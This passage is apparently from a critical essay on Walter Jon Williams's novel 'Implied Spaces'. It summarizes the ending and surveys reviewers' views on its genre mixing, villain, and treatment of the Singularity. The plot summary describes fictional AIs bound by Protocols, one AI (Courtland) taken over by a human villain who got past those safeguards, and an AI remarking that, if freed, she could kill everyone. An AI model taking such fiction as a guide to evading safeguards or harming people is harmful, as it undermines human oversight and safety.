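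Representatives of the various worlds meet to decide whether to unshackle the AIs or surrender. An unshackled AI could redesign itself and might quickly outgrow Courtland, but Bitsy has already remarked that she could kill everyone if she were free and wished them harm. The delegates would also be making the decision in a panic, with no obvious way to reverse it. Surrender would leave most people alive with their memories, but they would serve somebody else's purpose, and after a few days none of them would object.

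A delegate named Shenai then laments that they have no invisible shields or teleportation, and Aristide realizes that they might be able to get both. If somebody built the universe, its limits are arbitrary choices, like the rule that stops guns from working in Midgarth, and people who understand those limits may be able to change them. The idea depends on the discovery that drove Vindex to war.

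The AIs, still under the Protocols, find a new way to open wormholes. They use it to put everything within three astronomical units of the sun, three times the distance from the sun to the Earth, inside a pocket universe. The mass driver is now outside and can no longer reach them. They also build mass drivers inside other pocket universes, where Vindex cannot detect them until they fire, and use these to destroy both him and Courtland.

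So the delegates never have to find out what a free AI would do. Courtland also doesn't get the treatment that Aristide and Daljit received. Doctors can restore a converted human while everyone else carries on, but Courtland has an army, a captive population and a weapon that can destroy other AIs, so it is much harder to put to sleep and examine.

By the end, both sides have learned to place the far end of a wormhole anywhere in the universe, or in the past, which makes Vindex's expedition to the beginning of time possible. Aristide, who objected to the conscription, decides that the expedition is worth making after all, provided that everyone who goes has chosen to.

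CGN Book Reviews describes an epilogue in which the make-believe world of swords and sorcery has become real and the civilization that built it has faded into myth. The novel does not reveal how the Inept would justify themselves. Williams told Tan he had ideas for other books in the setting but would not write a direct sequel, because any answer to the questions at the end would be "a grand disappointment".

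## How reviewers received the book

Most critics enjoyed *Implied Spaces*, though few thought it Williams's best novel. The Science Fiction Awards Database's *Locus Awards 2009* lists it ninth of the nineteen science fiction novels in the 2009 *Locus* poll, one place above Alastair Reynolds's *House of Suns*. Neal Stephenson's *Anathem* won. Author Wars, a bibliography site, lists no other award nomination for *Implied Spaces*.

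Reviewers began praising the book before it reached the shops, and Williams collected their praise on his blog. In *Implied Spaces Reviews* (2008), he quoted Green Man Review, whose critic thought Alexandre Dumas might have produced something similar if he were alive and writing science fiction. A month later, in *Another Strong Tide of Reviews, Washing In* (2008), he quoted the novelist Tobias Buckell, who called it his favorite book of the year so far. *Another Splendid Review* (2008) quotes Fantasy Book Critic, whose reviewer put the book among the five best science fiction novels he had read that year.

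The reviews Williams collected are a favorable sample, since authors rarely collect their bad ones. One that he quoted in April and credited to "Fantasy Book" matches the publisher's description of the novel almost word for word.

The publisher's page quotes endorsements from three well-known writers, chosen to sell the book. Vernor Vinge wrote that Williams "wraps excellent adventure" around the question of what happens when technology reaches the edges of reality. Charles Stross, who wrote *Accelerando*, compared the novel to a guitar solo, and S. M. Stirling credited it with starting a new genre, "Sword & Singularity". On the same page, the publisher says that Williams builds on the "prophetic futurism" of Vinge and Stross, so both were recommending a book sold partly on their names. Stirling is apparently the "Steve Stirling" whom Williams thanks in the acknowledgments.

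### Whether the book takes the Singularity seriously

Gary K. Wolfe, reviewing the novel in *Locus* in May 2008, divided science fiction into a didactic tradition, whose ideas readers can use elsewhere, and a playful one, which he called "ludenic". Isaac Asimov worried about what robots would do to society, while Henry Kuttner seemed to feel that they were just fun to write about. Wolfe placed Williams with Kuttner and found his treatment of the Singularity often delightful, "if not always fully worked out".

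Kirkus Reviews (2008) took the book more seriously in a starred review in its April 1 issue. The reviewer wrote that it used the trappings of fantasy to investigate philosophical questions and called it a novel "of real depth", but gave this verdict in a single sentence and did not explain what made the book deep. The reviewer also wrote that the Eleven orbit Earth, when in the novel they orbit the sun.

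Two years later, the novelist Chris Moriarty made a better argument for the book's seriousness in *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction*. In *Books*, Moriarty (2010) called it by far the most entertaining of the five novels in that month's column and argued that it was also important. She wrote that every system of information, natural or artificial, evolves, but that most science fiction writers forget this when they imagine life after the Singularity, and give their futures tidy politics, static ecosystems and no mosquitoes. Williams instead made his hero a scholar of how artificial universes evolve. Moriarty thought this was new and lifted the book from space opera to "full-fledged hard sf", the kind that tries to get its science right.

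The opening chapters support Moriarty's argument, since the plants and animals of Midgarth's accidental desert are adapting faster than anyone expected. Vindex's claim that humanity is an unplanned by-product also supports it. In between, the novel mostly uses its worlds as Wolfe described, as settings for different kinds of adventure. Moriarty never mentions the Eleven, but her argument also applies to them, since they are artificial systems that have been changing for fifteen centuries under rules meant to stay fixed.

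Other critics disagreed on whether the book was hard science fiction. Wheeler wrote that it takes physics seriously, and offered as proof that the people who left for the stars don't impinge directly on the action. Vindex is one of those people, so Wheeler either was protecting the twist or chose a bad example. Joe Sherry, on his blog in October 2008, thought the novel was closer to fantasy "with impossibilities", and was relieved, because too much hard science numbed his mind. An undated review on a personal booklog judged that Wil McCarthy had thought through the implications of similar technology more thoroughly in his *Queendom of Sol* books.

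### The joins between genres

*Implied Spaces* changes genre every few chapters. Wolfe counted sword-and-sorcery, espionage, horror, romance, space opera and military science fiction. He liked the Screaming Cyborg Division in the military science fiction even better than the talking cat. He thought Williams's wit held the book together, despite "some creaky joints" between the big scenes.

Dustin Kurtz, a Manhattan bookseller, focused his Strange Horizons review on how the novel's parts are joined. He compared the book to a monster sewn together from the limbs of other books, with stitching so obvious that it becomes the most interesting thing to look at. After each adventure Aristide returns to Myriad City, the main city of Topaz, where he sits in laboratories and apartments discussing what has happened and what to do next. Kurtz estimated that these scenes make up about a quarter of the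 book and called them "relatively boring and poorly written interruptions". He also realized that they are implied spaces, because Williams wanted the adventures and needed something to go between them, just as Midgarth's mountains and farmland needed a desert.

Kurtz considered this a strength because the conversations remind readers that somebody wrote the book, which suits a story about who designed the world and what they intended. He suggested that Williams wanted readers to notice. This reading is clever but inconsistent, because conversations that Williams meant to stand out would be part of the design and therefore not implied spaces. It is simpler to suppose that an adventure novel with many settings needs scenes in which the characters rest.

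Kurtz also guessed that Williams had conceived the adventures separately and "smashed them together after the fact". There is some evidence for this. Dave Truesdale pointed out in a comment under Wolfe's review that about 145 pages, just over half the novel, had already appeared as a novella. That would explain one break in the story, but hardly all of them, because the first half already moves from fantasy to detective work.

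Christian Sauvé noticed the same alternation between exotic locations and "quiet chats in relaxing rooms", and wondered whether somebody could adapt the book for the theater. He described the novel as a mix CD of the coolest parts of recent science fiction, and had an "awful suspicion" that Williams was deliberately aiming at what fans already liked. Stross had praised Williams for knowing how to play power chords. Sauvé borrowed the phrase to ask whether Williams was playing them by calculation, since his recent books included a *Star Wars* tie-in and a military series much like other best sellers. Sauvé conceded that the charge was unfair, and still thought the book worth the price of a hardcover.

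Games probably influenced some of the book's structure. Kurtz noted that Williams had helped design at least two role-playing games and thought he had plotted the book with gaming conventions in mind. Moriarty enjoyed its jokes about gamers, and Rob H. Bedford, in his SFFWorld review, described Midgarth as *World of Warcraft* made real. Bedford liked the mixture of genres but found the pacing slightly uneven in the middle and the supporting characters thin.

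Sherry thought the fantasy chapters were not enough of a hook and that the novel took off only in chapter four, once he could see the real story. The booklog's reviewer thought Williams revealed the truth at almost exactly the right pace, but blamed the cover for giving it away. A reader who already knows that Midgarth is artificial has to wait several chapters for Aristide to admit it.

### The stakes, the villain and the ending

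Kurtz's most serious objection was that nothing in the book frightened him. The prose is flat and the settings keep changing, so readers have to judge the danger from how the characters react, and Aristide meets each disaster with a dry remark. "As they remain unimpressed, so then will I," Kurtz wrote. A short unsigned note on the website Eblong, *Williams, Walter Jon -- Implied Spaces*, contains a similar complaint, that the novel lacks a sense of scope even though its battles span universes.

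The backups must make this worse, because Aristide keeps dying and coming back. Williams seems to have intended the loyalty viruses to supply the danger, since a person can survive one and still be lost. That works when Daljit returns from the dead as an enemy and nobody notices, but less well when the hero makes a joke as entire armies burn.

Kurtz called Vindex "painfully corny" and blamed him for spoiling what should have been a moment of awe, the discovery that somebody made the universe. But he thought the discovery suited the novel's interest in craft and intention so well that it came off as a masterstroke. *Book Review* (2010), a post on the blog SFF Book Reviews, also praises the ideas surrounding the antagonist as almost worth the price of the book by themselves. Chris Nuttall of CGN Book Reviews took Vindex's question about the purpose of life seriously but was less impressed by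 his remedy, and asked whether the expedition was supposed to "seek recompense from God".

The Eblong note dismisses the making of universes as a gimmick without much thematic impact. This is the least convincing of the reviewers' criticisms. Vindex goes to war because he has learned that his own universe is artificial, and the loyal side survives by acting on the same discovery.

Nuttall found the ending too simplistic for his taste, though he thought it fitted the rest of the novel. The writer at SFF Book Reviews called it "poignant and sweet". Bedford thought the ending left the way wide open for a sequel, and Nuttall hoped for one. A reader who commented on Williams's blog also wanted a sequel, but decided that the book's closing poem would serve instead.

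### Zelazny and *Aristoi*

Critics compared the novel most often with the work of Roger Zelazny, whose *Lord of Light* Williams had named as a model, and with Williams's own *Aristoi*, a 1992 novel about a far-future elite. The two comparisons overlap, since the SF Encyclopedia entry *Williams, Walter Jon* says *Aristoi* evokes Zelazny. The entry also finds Zelazny's influence in the early novel *Knight Moves* and notes that Williams wrote a sequel to one of Zelazny's stories in 1990.

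Wolfe meant the comparison to Zelazny as a compliment, and also mentioned Philip José Farmer, another writer who built pocket universes for the fun of it. Williams was delighted, and wrote on his blog, "See if I get tired of it." The Eblong note makes the same comparison, but as a complaint, calling the book "minor Zelazny and minor WJW".

Several reviewers compared the novel unfavorably with Williams's earlier book *Aristoi*. According to the Eblong note, *Aristoi* did everything better except for the creation of universes. The booklog's reviewer also preferred it. The writer at SFF Book Reviews increasingly felt, as the story went on, that Williams was reworking the plot of *Aristoi*, down to the antagonist's motives, and ranked *Implied Spaces* last of the five Williams novels he had read. Wheeler, however, thought it was as full of adventure and ideas as *Aristoi*. Sauvé welcomed the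 book as a return to form after sixteen years, but thought that *Aristoi* had been ten years ahead of its time, while *Implied Spaces* was catching up with what other writers were doing.

Nuttall expected less of the book than the other reviewers did. He had disliked Williams's *Dread Empire's Fall* series so much that he kept Williams on a list of writers to avoid. He was "pleased (and astonished)" to find this book very good, though he thought it needed an appendix.

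### Later editions and influence

The novel has stayed available without becoming widely known. The Science Fiction Book Club had its own edition, and ten years after the paperback, Blackstone Publishing released a ten-and-a-half-hour audiobook, approximately, read by Kevin Kenerly. AudiobooksNow dates the download to April 2, 2019. The e-book is still on sale but has only two customer ratings in Apple's bookstore.

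There is little evidence of the novel's influence. The SF Encyclopedia's entry on Williams, updated in December 2025, has one sentence on it, which describes a hero who "grapples flourishingly with ornate crises" across various pocket universes and does not mention the AIs.

The idea in the title impressed at least one specialist. In August 2008, a reader signing as Jake wrote on Williams's blog that he was an architectural historian of Spanish colonial buildings and that nobody in his field had thought of implied spaces. He planned to use the concept, and cite Williams, in a history he was preparing of the mission at Pecos. He said the mission had no squinches but had other peculiarities that the idea would help explain. His comment described only a plan, and it concerned architecture, so it isn't evidence that the novel influenced AI safety research.

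### What critics wrote about the safeguards

Of fourteen reviews, in outlets ranging from *Locus* to personal blogs, only Nuttall's weighs the benefits of the safeguards on the Eleven against their drawbacks, and it does so in a single sentence. *Publishers Weekly* and one other reviewer mentioned the Asimovian rules in passing. Wheeler approved of the decision to stop AI power from growing, but did not discuss the rules. Sherry called the AIs "still enslaved" in a list of things he found fascinating, but did not elaborate.

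Some other reviews gave the impression of an ordinary robot rebellion. Sauvé promised readers "a renegade AI", and the Eblong note refers to a "runaway mind-controlling AI". In the novel, a human controls both the minds and the AI. On their night walk, Aristide asks Bitsy what else she wants to do, and Bedford read this as a question facing humanity once it has achieved everything.

The critics had some excuse, because how Vindex took over Courtland comes out late in the story and most of them were trying not to spoil it. Kurtz said he would not describe the final discovery, and a reviewer who must hide the villain's identity can hardly explain how he got past the Protocols. The Singularity was also a literary fashion in 2008, and Wolfe called it the "current boy-band of SF ideas".
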